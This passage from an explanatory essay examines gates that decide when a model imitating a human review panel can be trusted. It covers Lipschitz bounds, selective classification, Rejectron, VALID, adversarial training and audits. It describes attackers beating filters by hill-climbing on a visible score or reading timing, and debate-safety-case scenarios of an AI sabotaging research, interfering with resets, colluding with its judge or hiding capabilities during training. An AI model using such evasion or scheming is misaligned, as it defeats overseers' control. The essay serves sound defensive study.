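k(Q) = −log p(Q)

Here p(Q) is the probability that a person asked for a random question would come up with Q, using any method that isn't actively malicious. Splitting a question yields simpler pieces if each piece reveals little about the whole. For example, "When did this happen?" could help establish whether an event caused the Great Depression, or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu, so it is more common than either of those questions. Suppose overseers split each question into 16 pieces, and half of all random questions arise as pieces of other questions. A piece is then simpler than its source if nobody could guess the source from the piece with more than a 1-in-32 chance of being right.

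He estimates that ten people, each writing a message every 30 seconds, could try about two million a year, and that a deliberate search would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling. He would feel fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random messages contain no attack and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰, but he isn't sure where in between attacks would start to appear. If all messages were equally likely, a set of 10⁸ would have room for every two-word message from a vocabulary of 10,000. The ten-word questions counted in the previous section already number 10³⁰.

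These figures are one researcher's intuitions about a careful, well-briefed person. Random sampling can also miss an attack. An attack with a probability of 1 in 10⁸ has a 37% chance of not appearing among 10⁸ random messages. For a hard guarantee, testers would have to list the permitted messages and check each one. Checking 10⁸ messages at 30 seconds each would take about 400 person-years, which a large organisation could afford.

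Even if the answer to each part of a question is safe, the combined answer may not be. In Christiano's example, one overseer describes what a user wants and another works out which behaviour best fits that description. Each step looks harmless, but together they optimise for a description that may be wrong, and neither gives the user a chance to correct it.

The proposal also gives up skills that people can't break into steps. Someone who has learned French from examples may be able to translate a sentence only by reading all of it. If each overseer sees just a few words, the translation gets worse, and if the work is split further, the group may only be able to recommend a dictionary. Christiano describes the result as an "impoverished overseer" that can respond only to the billion most common questions. He thinks this may be acceptable if the group can still learn to use outside knowledge,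 such as human translators, but consulting outsiders brings back some of the risk.

A critic replied online that judgement may be a skill of the same kind. People often can't explain how they recognise what a request means or what would count as helping, so overseers who see only fragments might take everything too literally. Christiano has a partial answer for images, based on a few rounds of a game in which two debaters argue about what a picture shows. One says it shows a cat because the ears are pointed, then supports this with two lines that meet at a certain angle, and so on until the judge needs to look at only one pixel. He believes an honest debater can win quite easily.

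The company would face the critic's problem with a customer's question about its earphones. Overseers could split it into smaller questions about the product, the price and the date of purchase, and answer each correctly. The final verdict would still be wrong unless someone also asked whether the company takes back opened earphones.

### Assuming that answers change slowly

Another approach allows any input but assumes a limit on how quickly the right answer changes from one input to the next. Let f(x) now be the model's estimate of the share of reviewers who would approve, from 0 to 1, and f*(x) the true share. Suppose that neither changes by more than L per unit of distance. If the model's error on a tested input xᵢ is at most e, and x lies within r of xᵢ, then

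|f(x) − f*(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(xᵢ)| + |f(xᵢ) − f*(xᵢ)| + |f*(xᵢ) − f*(x)| ≤ Lr + e + Lr = e + 2Lr

With L = 1, r = 0.1 and e = 0.05, the error is at most 0.25. This limit applies to every input within 0.1 of such a test, including inputs found by an adversary. If the model estimates 80% approval for one of these inputs, at least 55% of reviewers would approve, so the company can safely act on the majority. If the estimate is 70%, the true figure could be as low as 45%, so the gate should refuse.

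The difficulty is that the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. Suppose the inputs fill a cube with sides of length 1, and every point must lie within 0.1 of a test along each axis. Each test covers 0.2 of an axis, so each axis needs five positions, and m dimensions need 5ᵐ tests. Halving the distance to 0.05 reduces the guaranteed error bound to 0.15 but requires ten positions per axis, or 10ᵐ tests in total.

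| Dimensions | Tests for an error of at most 0.25 | Tests for an error of at most 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 100 |
| 3 | 125 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 10,000,000,000 |
| 300 | about 5 × 10²⁰⁹ | 10³⁰⁰ |

These counts assume that distance is the largest difference along any axis. With straight-line distance, the corner of a ten-dimensional cell is about 0.32 from its test, and the same 9,765,625 tests guarantee only that the error is at most 0.68.

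A gate can refuse everything far from a test, so it doesn't have to cover the whole cube. In ten dimensions, however, the company's 10,000 tests would cover at most 0.1% of the cube. Real questions cluster, so the gate might accept a much larger share of them than 0.1%. But an embedding has hundreds of dimensions, and ordinary questions may still lie too far apart.

The assumption about L is a more serious weakness, because nobody can check it for human judgement. It has to hold for every pair of questions, including pairs that no one has thought of, and tests can only show that L is too small. Suppose the embedding places "Can I return this before opening it?" and "Can I return this after opening it?" 0.02 apart, and approval of the answer "yes" falls from 95% to 10% between them. L must be at least 42.5, so with r = 0.1 the bound on the error becomes 8.55, which is useless on a scale from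 0 to 1. To restore a bound of 0.25, the gate would have to refuse anything more than about 0.0024 from a test, and another pair might require an even larger L.

Engineers can calculate an upper limit on L for the model from its network's weights, though the result is often very loose, but they have no comparable calculation for people. L also depends on the chosen distance. Physical targets can be easier because their limits may be known. For example, a robot arm that can't move faster than one metre per second will be within ten centimetres of its last measured position a tenth of a second later.

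### Accepting only where every possible rule agrees

The company might instead assume that the panel follows some rule from a known family. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, show how to build a gate with no false acceptances under this assumption. The gate accepts a new input only if all the rules in the family that fit every recorded verdict give the same answer for it. The panel's true rule is one of them, so that answer must be correct.

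Suppose the panel approves refunds up to some fixed amount. It has approved every tested refund of £40 or less and rejected every one of £60 or more. All the remaining rules approve £35 and reject £75, so the gate accepts both questions. Some of the rules approve £48 and others reject it, so the gate refuses that question. A fraudster can try any amount and will get either a correct verdict or a refusal.

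No other gate with this guarantee can accept more questions, because the argument about the two panels still applies whenever two of the remaining rules disagree on a question.

The acceptance rate does depend on where the questions come from. For a family of N rules and m tested questions drawn at random from the reference distribution, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

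acceptance rate ≥ 1 − (N ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

With 1,000 rules, 10,000 tests and δ = 0.05, the gate accepts at least 93% of questions from that distribution. With 20,000 rules, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. The formula depends on N itself, while bounds for ordinary learning depend only on its logarithm, but El-Yaniv and Wiener show that for some families no gate without errors can do much better.

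Even simple infinite families can be much worse. Suppose each input is a point on a plane and each rule is a straight line separating approvals from rejections. El-Yaniv and Wiener place the inputs on two arcs that curve toward each other, with the true line between them. The area where all remaining lines agree on approval is a polygon whose corners are tested points on one arc. Because the arc is curved, the polygon touches it only at those corners. The same happens on the other arc, so the gate accepts almost no untested inputs, however many points the company tests.

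The result is better for inputs that form bell-shaped clusters, where El-Yaniv and Wiener prove a useful acceptance rate. They also give a fast way to run the gate for straight-line rules. The gate adds the new point to the recorded verdicts, first as an approval and then as a rejection, and each time checks whether a line can still separate the approvals from the rejections. If a line can separate them in both cases, the gate refuses the point.

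The company would have trouble finding a suitable family. A short list of refund rules would give a high acceptance rate, but the panel probably doesn't follow any of them exactly. A large neural network can represent almost any rule, so the family of all such networks might include the panel's rule, but then networks that fit the data would disagree with each other on nearly every untested question. Ensemble scores are a rough compromise. For example, MOReL checks agreement among only four networks instead of all that fit the data, so it accepts far more questions but loses the guarantee.

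A mistaken record can also make this gate fail by eliminating the true rule. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011) showed in *Agnostic Selective Classification* that even when no rule in the family is perfect, a gate can match the best rule in the family on every input it accepts, under some conditions on the family and the data. But that rule may be wrong about the panel, and the exact method is so hard to compute that they use an approximation.

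### Looking at the adversary's inputs first

If a gate's boundary is fixed in advance, an adversary who finds one input that it wrongly accepts can submit that input again and again. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by having the gate process a whole batch of new inputs, which need no labels, before accepting any of them. The method allows for an adversary who knows everything in advance, including the simulator, the algorithm and the target's true answers.

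Their algorithm, Rejectron, also needs a family of rules that includes the target. It starts with a simulator f that fits all n labelled examples and receives a batch of n new inputs. Then it repeats these steps:

1. Search the family for the rule c with the highest value of

   (share of the batch still accepted on which c and f disagree) − (n + 1) · (share of the labelled examples on which they disagree)

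2. If that value is greater than a limit ε, refuse every input on which c and f disagree, and search again.
3. Otherwise, stop and accept whatever remains.

The penalty for a single disagreement on the labelled examples is larger than any possible gain on the batch, so the chosen rule always fits the recorded verdicts. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

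In the refund example, suppose f sets the limit at £50, while the panel's real limit is £45. A fraudster fills 3,000 of the 10,000 places in the batch with requests for £48. A rule with a limit of £45 fits all the recorded verdicts but disagrees with f on 30% of the batch, so the algorithm refuses these requests. If the batch contains only one request for £48, the disagreement is 0.01%, so the algorithm accepts the request and the company pays a refund that the panel would have rejected.

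The target is in the family and fits the labelled examples, so the algorithm can always choose it. When the algorithm stops, no rule it can choose, including the target, disagrees with f on more than a fraction ε of the batch. False acceptances therefore make up at most a fraction ε of the batch, whatever inputs the adversary chose. The algorithm also never refuses a labelled example, so it seldom refuses new inputs from the same distribution.

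To balance errors against refusals, Goldwasser and colleagues set

ε = √((2d/n) · log₂ 2n) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

where d is the family's VC dimension. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm also refuses at most this fraction of inputs from the original distribution. Apart from the logarithms, the bound is of order √(d/n), so halving it takes about four times as many examples. For some families, no algorithm can do better than this order.

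The bound limits the share of errors, which shrinks as n grows. The number of errors it allows gets larger. These figures assume δ = 0.05:

| Labelled examples, and size of batch | d = 1: share | d = 1: errors allowed | d = 10: share | d = 10: errors allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.4% | about 540 | 17% | about 1,700 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.65% | about 6,500 | 2.0% | about 20,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.074% | about 74,000 | 0.23% | about 230,000 |

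The refund rules have a VC dimension of 1, so the bound would allow a fraudster about 540 wrongly approved refunds in a batch of 10,000. At £48 each, they would cost the company nearly £26,000. It might be able to bear that loss, and an ordinary gate with the same weakness could have approved all 10,000. But limiting the share of errors gives no protection when a single accepted error could be disastrous.

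The company could set ε below 1/n, so that the algorithm continues until no rule that fits the records disagrees with f on any accepted input. The algorithm would then guarantee no errors in the batch, as El-Yaniv and Wiener's gate does. But the bound on refusals, which grows roughly as d/(nε), would then exceed 100%, so the gate might refuse everything.

The company could hold refund requests until the end of the day and check them as a batch, but a customer in a live chat wants an answer at once. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a late check can still be worthwhile, for example if a website removes offensive images hours after they appear. A developer training a chatbot against a simulator could treat each round of answers as a batch. The limit on errors would apply to every round, even as the chatbot changed in response to earlier ones, provided the panel's rule stayed the same and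 belonged to the family.

If the best rule in the family is wrong on up to a fraction η of inputs, errors and refusals together can't in general fall below the order of √η. If the best rule has a 1% error rate, errors and refusals could therefore total around 10%. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn that refusals may affect some groups of people more than others. Where the training data under-represent a group, they recommend collecting better data or not using machine learning.

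In a small experiment with handwritten letters, they trained a classifier, found letters it misread, and repeated these many times in the test batch. Any gate that fixed its boundary without seeing the batch would fail against this attack if it accepted even one of the misread letters. They also tested a natural change by adding capital letters to a batch for a classifier trained only on lower-case ones. A simple version of their method, which compares the training and test inputs without using labels, kept accuracy high and refused mostly the repeated letters or the capitals.

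### Limiting what a system can output

A guarantee can also cover every prompt by limiting the outputs instead of checking the inputs. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) does this for chatbots that should stay on one topic, such as medicine. Its method, VALID, uses a capable language model and a much smaller "guide" model that is trained only on text about the permitted topic and never receives the user's prompt.

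Let P(y | x) be the probability that the capable model writes response y to prompt x, G(y) the probability that the guide gives to y, and N the number of tokens in y. A token is a word or part of one. The capable model writes a response, and the system returns it only if

log₂ [P(y | x) / G(y)] ≤ kN

where the designer chooses k. If the response fails, the model tries again, up to T times in total, and then the system abstains. For every prompt x,

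probability that the system returns y ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y)

The model returns y on a given attempt only if it writes y, which has probability P(y | x), and y passes the check, which requires P(y | x) to be at most 2^(kN) · G(y). The probability of returning y on that attempt is therefore at most 2^(kN) · G(y), and allowing several attempts multiplies this limit by at most T. The limit doesn't depend on the prompt, so no choice of wording can raise it for a particular response.

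Suppose k = 5, T = 1 and a response has ten tokens. If the response is off topic and the guide gives each token a probability of 1 in 1,024, then G(y) is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The chance that the system returns this response is at most 2⁵⁰ · 2⁻¹⁰⁰ = 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵. If the response is on topic and the guide gives each token a probability of 1 in 16, the bound is 2¹⁰, which has no effect because a probability is never more than 1.

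Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare, computing news and medical questions. They set k so that the system refused 10% of responses on the permitted topic. In all three cases, 95% of the off-topic responses had a limit below 10⁻¹⁰. The medical guide had 184 million parameters and the main model had eight billion. Tightening the limits made the medical system less useful. The score below counts a medical question only if the model answers it correctly and the system accepts the full correct answer.

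| Limit on each off-topic response tested | Score on medical questions |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

The guarantee covers every prompt, but it limits the probability of each response separately. To limit the chance of any off-topic response, the designer would have to add up the limits for all of them, and there are far too many to list. If a million responses each had a limit of 10⁻⁵, the total would be 10, which is useless as a limit because a probability can't exceed 1. Emde and colleagues therefore check a finite set of off-topic responses and treat it as representative of the rest. An adversary could look for an off-topic response outside that set to which the guide gives a high probability, perhaps by asking the model to begin with a particular string of symbols. The researchers think this is unlikely to produce anything coherent and harmful, because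 the guide has never learned about subjects such as bomb-making.

A response can also be on topic but wrong. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot, for which "Once a year" is a good answer to how often a tax report is due. If someone asks how often to shower, the system may give the same answer because the guide can't detect that the question has changed. Training the main model to repeat the question's subject in its response would help in this case. But the guide may also be unable to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, such as "You can return opened earphones" and "You can't return opened earphones".

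VALID could therefore stop the company's chatbot from writing poems or giving medical advice, but it can't check whether a promised refund is correct. It would do even less for the panel simulator, whose only outputs are "yes" and "no". Both are always on topic, so a guide that isn't given the question would have no basis for blocking either.

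## Threat assumptions under which a gate still helps

A gate that wrongly accepts some questions may still be worth having if the company can assume that whoever sends the questions is not looking for these errors, cannot search well enough to find them, or would gain little from finding one. The company must also be able to tolerate the gate's refusals.

### Nobody chooses inputs to exploit the gate

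Under this assumption, the sender's choice of question doesn't depend on the mistakes of the gate or the model. This is true of customers asking where their parcel is. The 0.1% limit from 3,000 clean tests then applies without correction, provided the mix of questions stays the same.

The company can partly check the assumption by tracking how often the gate refuses a question. The gate's threshold, set on 1,000 held-out questions, sends about 5% of ordinary questions to the panel. A month with 10,000 questions should therefore have about 350 to 650 refusals, allowing for chance in both the threshold and the new questions. If there are 900, the questions have probably changed.

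However, an attack can leave the refusal rate almost unchanged. If a fraudster adds 100 copies of one accepted question to the month's 10,000, the rate falls from 5% to 4.95%. The company should therefore also look for near-identical questions and ask who would profit from a wrong verdict. If anyone would, the assumption is weak even if no one has attempted an attack yet.

It can also fail without a deliberate attack. Suppose a customer happens to word a request in a way that wins an undeserved refund, then mentions the wording on a forum. Other customers copy it, many believing they are entitled to the money. Their requests now depend on the model's error. Training the chatbot on the model's verdicts has the same effect, and so does a debate in which trained debaters choose the judge's questions.

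### Attempts are few and blind

Suppose someone is looking for an error, but each attempt has the same chance p of being a false acceptance and the attacker learns nothing from failures. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1%, this gives:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one false acceptance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

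A limit of 100 attempts would therefore stop most such attackers, and a limit of 10,000 would stop almost none. The limit has to apply to each person, not each account, because a fraudster with 100 accounts and 100 attempts on each has 10,000 attempts. The value of p also has to be measured on questions like the attacker's. The company measured its 0.1% on customers' questions, and a fraudster will probably send stranger ones. The company could hire people to attack the gate blind, but it would need about 3,000 failed attempts to support p = 0.1%, and the result would apply only to attackers who work the way those people did.

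The calculation no longer holds once the attacker gets feedback. Suppose a false refund request gets through only if the attacker makes ten yes-or-no choices of wording correctly. A random attempt succeeds one time in 1,024, or about 0.1%, so the attacker needs about 710 attempts for an even chance of success. Now suppose the gate displays its score, and the score rises with each correct choice. The attacker can change one choice at a time and keep the changes that help, so 11 attempts are always enough.

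The company should therefore hide the score, but the timing of a reply still reveals the gate's decision, because an instant verdict means the gate accepted the question and a delay means the question went to the panel. An attacker who has a copy of the gate, or has trained a good imitation of it, can search privately for a question that works and send only that one.

In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured how far training could raise the effort needed to find an input that a classifier wrongly accepts. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues paired a language model that continued short stories with a classifier that rejected any continuation in which a character was injured. The classifier screened for harm instead of unfamiliarity, but an attacker's task was the same as with a coverage gate.

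Contractors first wrote injurious continuations that the classifier missed, and the researchers trained it on these and on paraphrases of them. The researchers then gave the contractors a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. After training the classifier on the resulting examples as well, the researchers measured how long a contractor took to find another injurious continuation that it missed.

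| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After adversarial training | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

Training doubled the time contractors needed to beat the classifier, but giving them the tool removed most of that gain. With the tool, they needed 26 minutes to beat the trained classifier, only six more than they had needed to beat the original without it.

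An ordinary test would not have shown the improvement, because the original and final classifiers each missed two of the 2,447 injurious continuations in a fresh random sample. They missed so few because their thresholds were strict enough to reject about a quarter of harmless continuations. People still judged the filtered stories about as good as the unfiltered ones, since the language model could replace a rejected continuation with another. The company with the review panel can't replace a customer's question.

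The search would probably be easier for an expert than these times suggest. The contractors tended to find borderline injuries, especially against the trained classifier. The researchers used the same tool with different tactics and found more blatant ones. Even a 44-minute search is worthwhile for a question that yields £50 each time someone sends it.

Assumptions that attackers are weak also become outdated quickly. In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues tried to train a language model to carry out attacks but failed. A more capable model might succeed, and many copies of it could search at once and share their findings. Limiting attempts relies on attackers not pooling what they learn, and hiding the score relies on them being unable to break in and read it. The company would have to repeat its tests with each new generation of AI systems.

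### Single errors do little harm, and someone checks for them

Suppose a false acceptance costs the company at most £50, and the company sends a random 5% of accepted questions to the panel as an audit. If the model gives wrong answers to m accepted questions, the chance that the audit misses all of them is 0.95ᵐ.

| Wrong answers | Chance that the audit misses them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 60% |
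| 100 | 0.6% |

On average, the first wrong answer to reach the panel is the 20th, by which time the company has lost about £1,000. It loses more while the panel deliberates and engineers correct the fault. These losses may be acceptable for refunds. If one wrong answer could ruin the company, the audit would miss it 95% of the time, and catching it would help only if the panel replied before the damage was done.

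To rely on an audit, the company needs to know the most harm a single verdict can do, choose the sample at random, and keep the choice secret until the chatbot has answered. It also needs reviewers who can recognise errors. If reviewers have an independent one-in-five chance of recognising each error, the chance of missing all 100 wrong answers rises from 0.6% with perfect reviewers to 37%. If the 100 answers share a single flaw, which the reviewers have a one-in-five chance of understanding, the chance of missing them all is 80%, even though the average detection rate is the same.

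AI systems may produce errors of this second kind. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that optimisation concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those reviewers are least likely to catch. It adds that systems with the same weights, data and training may make more closely related mistakes than a group of people would. The paper is about AI systems that do safety research, but a chatbot trained on a simulator's verdicts faces similar pressures. The company can test its reviewers by planting known errors in the audit, but only the kinds of error it already understands.

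*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) bases its argument on the assumption that single errors do little harm. A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system will be safe where it is used. In this one, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman system for research. One copy advises the staff but can't run code. Another works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, doing what would take people one or two weeks, and sends back a research paper, after which the company resets the data centre. The main danger is that this second copy sabotages the research, for example by producing false results.

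Following earlier work by Christiano, a setting is called low-stakes if ρk is small compared with everything at stake, where ρ is the most that one decision can cost and k is the number of decisions before the company retrains the system. With a perfect training objective, the system's total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, can be kept to the order of ρk√T. If ρ is £50 and k is 200, the average loss per decision is on the order of £10 after a million decisions and £1 after 100 million. These figures leave out a constant factor, so the real ones could be several times higher.

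The company trains the system through debate, and a simulated judge decides who wins. This works only if people are not systematically wrong too often about reality and the simulator is not systematically wrong too often about people. Buhl and colleagues suggest checking the people through trial debates and, in fields such as mathematics, against known answers. They worry mainly that the simulator might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the system it is judging, and they propose testing whether it is capable of this. A coverage gate could help with the simulator's unintentional mistakes, but only on questions like those it was tested on, and the debaters would influence which questions arose.

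If the training works, the system makes errors in at most a fraction ε′ of cases. Retraining it every k steps is meant to keep the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε, during use. In its online version of the argument, UK AISI assumes that every remaining error has the worst possible outcome, as if a maximally competent schemer had chosen it. Sabotage requires at least Z bad actions, so the company must show that the system is very unlikely to take that many in one run.

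Suppose a run contains 1,000 actions, ε is 0.1% and Z is 10. If errors are independent, about one run in nine million contains ten or more. If Z is 1, 63% of runs contain enough errors for sabotage. But ε is an average, so a system that makes no errors in 99 runs and 100 in the next has the same ε, and it could commit sabotage in 1% of its runs.

Resetting the data centre is supposed to stop errors from accumulating across runs. UK AISI acknowledges that the system might interfere with the resets, or that separate runs might coordinate without communicating because they use the same underlying system. Retraining could make the system more capable, so that sabotage would take fewer bad actions. A series of papers could also mislead readers without containing a false statement that the judge would catch.

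Before using a paper, the company has a separately trained checker debate the paper several times and rejects it unless every debate finds it true. If a false paper had an independent 50% chance of passing each debate, about one in 1,000 false papers would pass ten. But if the simulated judge had a blind spot that covered the paper's flaw, ten debates would be little better than one. Bowkis and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the debate safety case, now say that existing debate protocols may not work because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

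UK AISI considers the argument not very strong with current techniques. For example, the argument depends on evidence that the system isn't avoiding good strategies during training to keep them from being reinforced, and nobody yet knows how to get robust evidence of that. The argument also fails in high-stakes settings, where a few errors can cause a disaster before the system can be retrained. UK AISI thinks the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably operate in such settings. It hopes that earlier systems, used under careful conditions, could do safety research while the stakes of each action are still low.

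### The fallback is affordable

If customers send 100,000 questions a month and the gate refuses 5%, the panel has 5,000 to judge, which takes about 83 hours at one a minute. An attacker who can't get a wrong verdict can still send 20,000 strange questions and add about 333 hours of work. The company can check whether the panel copes with several times its normal load. If the panel can't cope, tired reviewers may make more mistakes, or managers may loosen the threshold to reduce the queue.

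The cost should fall over time if the simulator learns from the answers it receives. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a system that imitates a person's choices and asks the person when it is unsure. It keeps a collection of candidate models of the person and gives more weight to those that have predicted the person's choices well. At each step, it uses only the leading candidates. For each possible action a, it takes the lowest probability that any of them gives, and it acts with that probability:

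p(a) = min over leading models π of π(a)

These minimums usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, θ = 1 − Σ p(a), it asks the person to choose.

Suppose one leading model gives the panel a 90% chance of approving an answer, and another gives 60%. The lowest probabilities across the two models are 60% for approval and 10% for rejection, so the system approves the answer itself 60% of the time, rejects it 10% of the time and asks the panel the other 30%. As evidence accumulates and the leading models' predictions converge, it asks less often.

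One kind of gate accepts a question only when every rule that fits the records agrees. In a probabilistic version of this gate, the system never chooses an action itself with a higher probability than the person would, so it never chooses an action that the person would never take. This holds whatever inputs an adversary sends, as long as the true model of the person is among the leading models.

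A model counts as leading if its weight is at least a chosen fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all models ranked above it. If the true model starts with weight w, it stays among the leading models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. With w = 0.1 and α = 0.001, that probability is at least 99%. A smaller α lets more models count as leading, which is safer but leads to more questions.

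The main theorem limits how often the system asks. If |A| is the number of possible actions and θₜ is the chance of asking at step t, then

expected value of Σ θₜ³ ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

The system can still ask infinitely many questions, as long as they become rarer. For example, if the probability of asking at step t is 1/√t, the cubes of these probabilities have a finite sum of about 2.6. The system would never stop asking, but it would ask about 200 questions in the first 10,000 steps (2%) and about 2,000 in the first million (0.2%).

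The bound is also very loose. With two actions and the values of α and w above, it is about 500 billion, so the system could ask the panel about each of the first 500 billion questions without exceeding it. That would take far longer than the company could wait.

A small simulation gave much better results. In it, an employee of a travel agency chooses restaurant features for three demanding clients, who leave if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator considered about half a million models of the employee. In 20 runs of 32,768 time steps each, it asked an average of 487 questions, and no client left. Clients wanted a recommendation in about three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked a question on roughly 4% of requests.

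In the simulation, the true model of the employee was one of the candidates. Cohen and colleagues say this assumption is often unrealistic, because a computer model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person. If all the leading models share a mistake about the panel, they agree, so the system doesn't ask.

A candidate model might also be hostile. Christiano has suggested that a powerful predictor could give weight to a model that imitates people accurately until it deviates at a well-chosen moment. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply that such a model would be too complicated to get much weight. Taking the lowest probability gives some protection even if they are wrong, because when the hostile model deviates, it disagrees with the true one and the system asks the person, provided the true model is still among the leading ones.

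Asking a person for help takes their time and can also lower the quality of the work. In an online discussion of a human imitator that asks for help, one participant wondered how a person called in halfway through a programming task would know what the imitator had been trying to do. Someone replied that the person could read the recent actions and the documentation. The participant then pointed out that the imitator would be copying someone with amnesia who relied on notes and who wouldn't program as well as usual.

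### Declining to answer

Sometimes nobody can reliably answer a refused question, so the only fallback is to give no answer. In an exchange about the debate safety case, Geoffrey Irving and Wei Dai, who writes on philosophy and AI safety, discussed whether giving no answer would be acceptable.

Dai worried that the debaters might lead the judge to unfamiliar kinds of questions, gradually or suddenly, by accident or on purpose. The simulator could fail on these questions, and so could the people it simulated, who might be confused or manipulated by a kind of question they had never considered. Dai thought people handle such questions through philosophical reasoning, which is slow and may be difficult for a machine to learn.

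Another participant replied that the company could keep the questions asked in deployment similar to those in training and continue retraining the simulated judges. Dai doubted that this would be easy and pointed out that the problem could also arise during training. Irving broadly shared the concern and wanted protocols that reported uncertainty when a debate's questions differed too much from those people usually get right. He also suggested formalising parts of a subject, with people checking the formal rules on familiar questions, so that later steps would need less human judgement.

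Dai objected that nobody could quickly become confident in such a formalisation. In decision theory, for example, proposals that first looked good had turned out to be flawed. Irving answered that a flawed theory, such as Newtonian physics, can still be useful within limits. Dai replied that people can see that these theories give wrong answers to some questions, but can't formally characterise where they are right. He thought it would be disastrous for an AI system to use Newtonian physics for every physics question, especially with adversaries around.

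Irving answered that people can know where they have tested a theory without knowing the better theory that will replace it. Physicists knew the range of energies and lengths over which they had tested Newton's laws, and problems appeared long before relativity and quantum mechanics explained them. Debaters could therefore argue that a question lies outside the tested range, which should be easier than arguing for the unknown theory. The system would then decline the question. Irving accepted that this would limit what the system could do, because people couldn't use the better theory even if the AI systems knew it.

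This coverage gate has a boundary that people can argue about, and it works well for Newtonian physics because speed affects the formula's error and is easy to measure. At 1% of the speed of light, Newton's formula for kinetic energy is less than 0.01% too low. At half the speed of light, it is 19% too low. A designer can choose a tolerable error and calculate the speed at which to stop using the formula. For philosophical questions, and for most of the company's questions about refunds, nobody has a similar measure of how far a question is from the tested ones. Dai's objection is therefore strongest in the areas where he expected the most trouble. He also thought Irving was underestimating how confused decision theory still is.

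Dai and Irving also discussed the disadvantages of refusal. Dai asked how competitive a system built this way needed to be. Irving conceded that the cap would be fatal if success depended on having the better theory, as in a contest between AI systems where a better theory gave one side a decisive advantage. He thought there was a reasonable chance of avoiding that situation, but offered no way to test for it in advance. The company with the chatbot can at least measure the effect of its refusals by counting the customers who leave after waiting for the panel.
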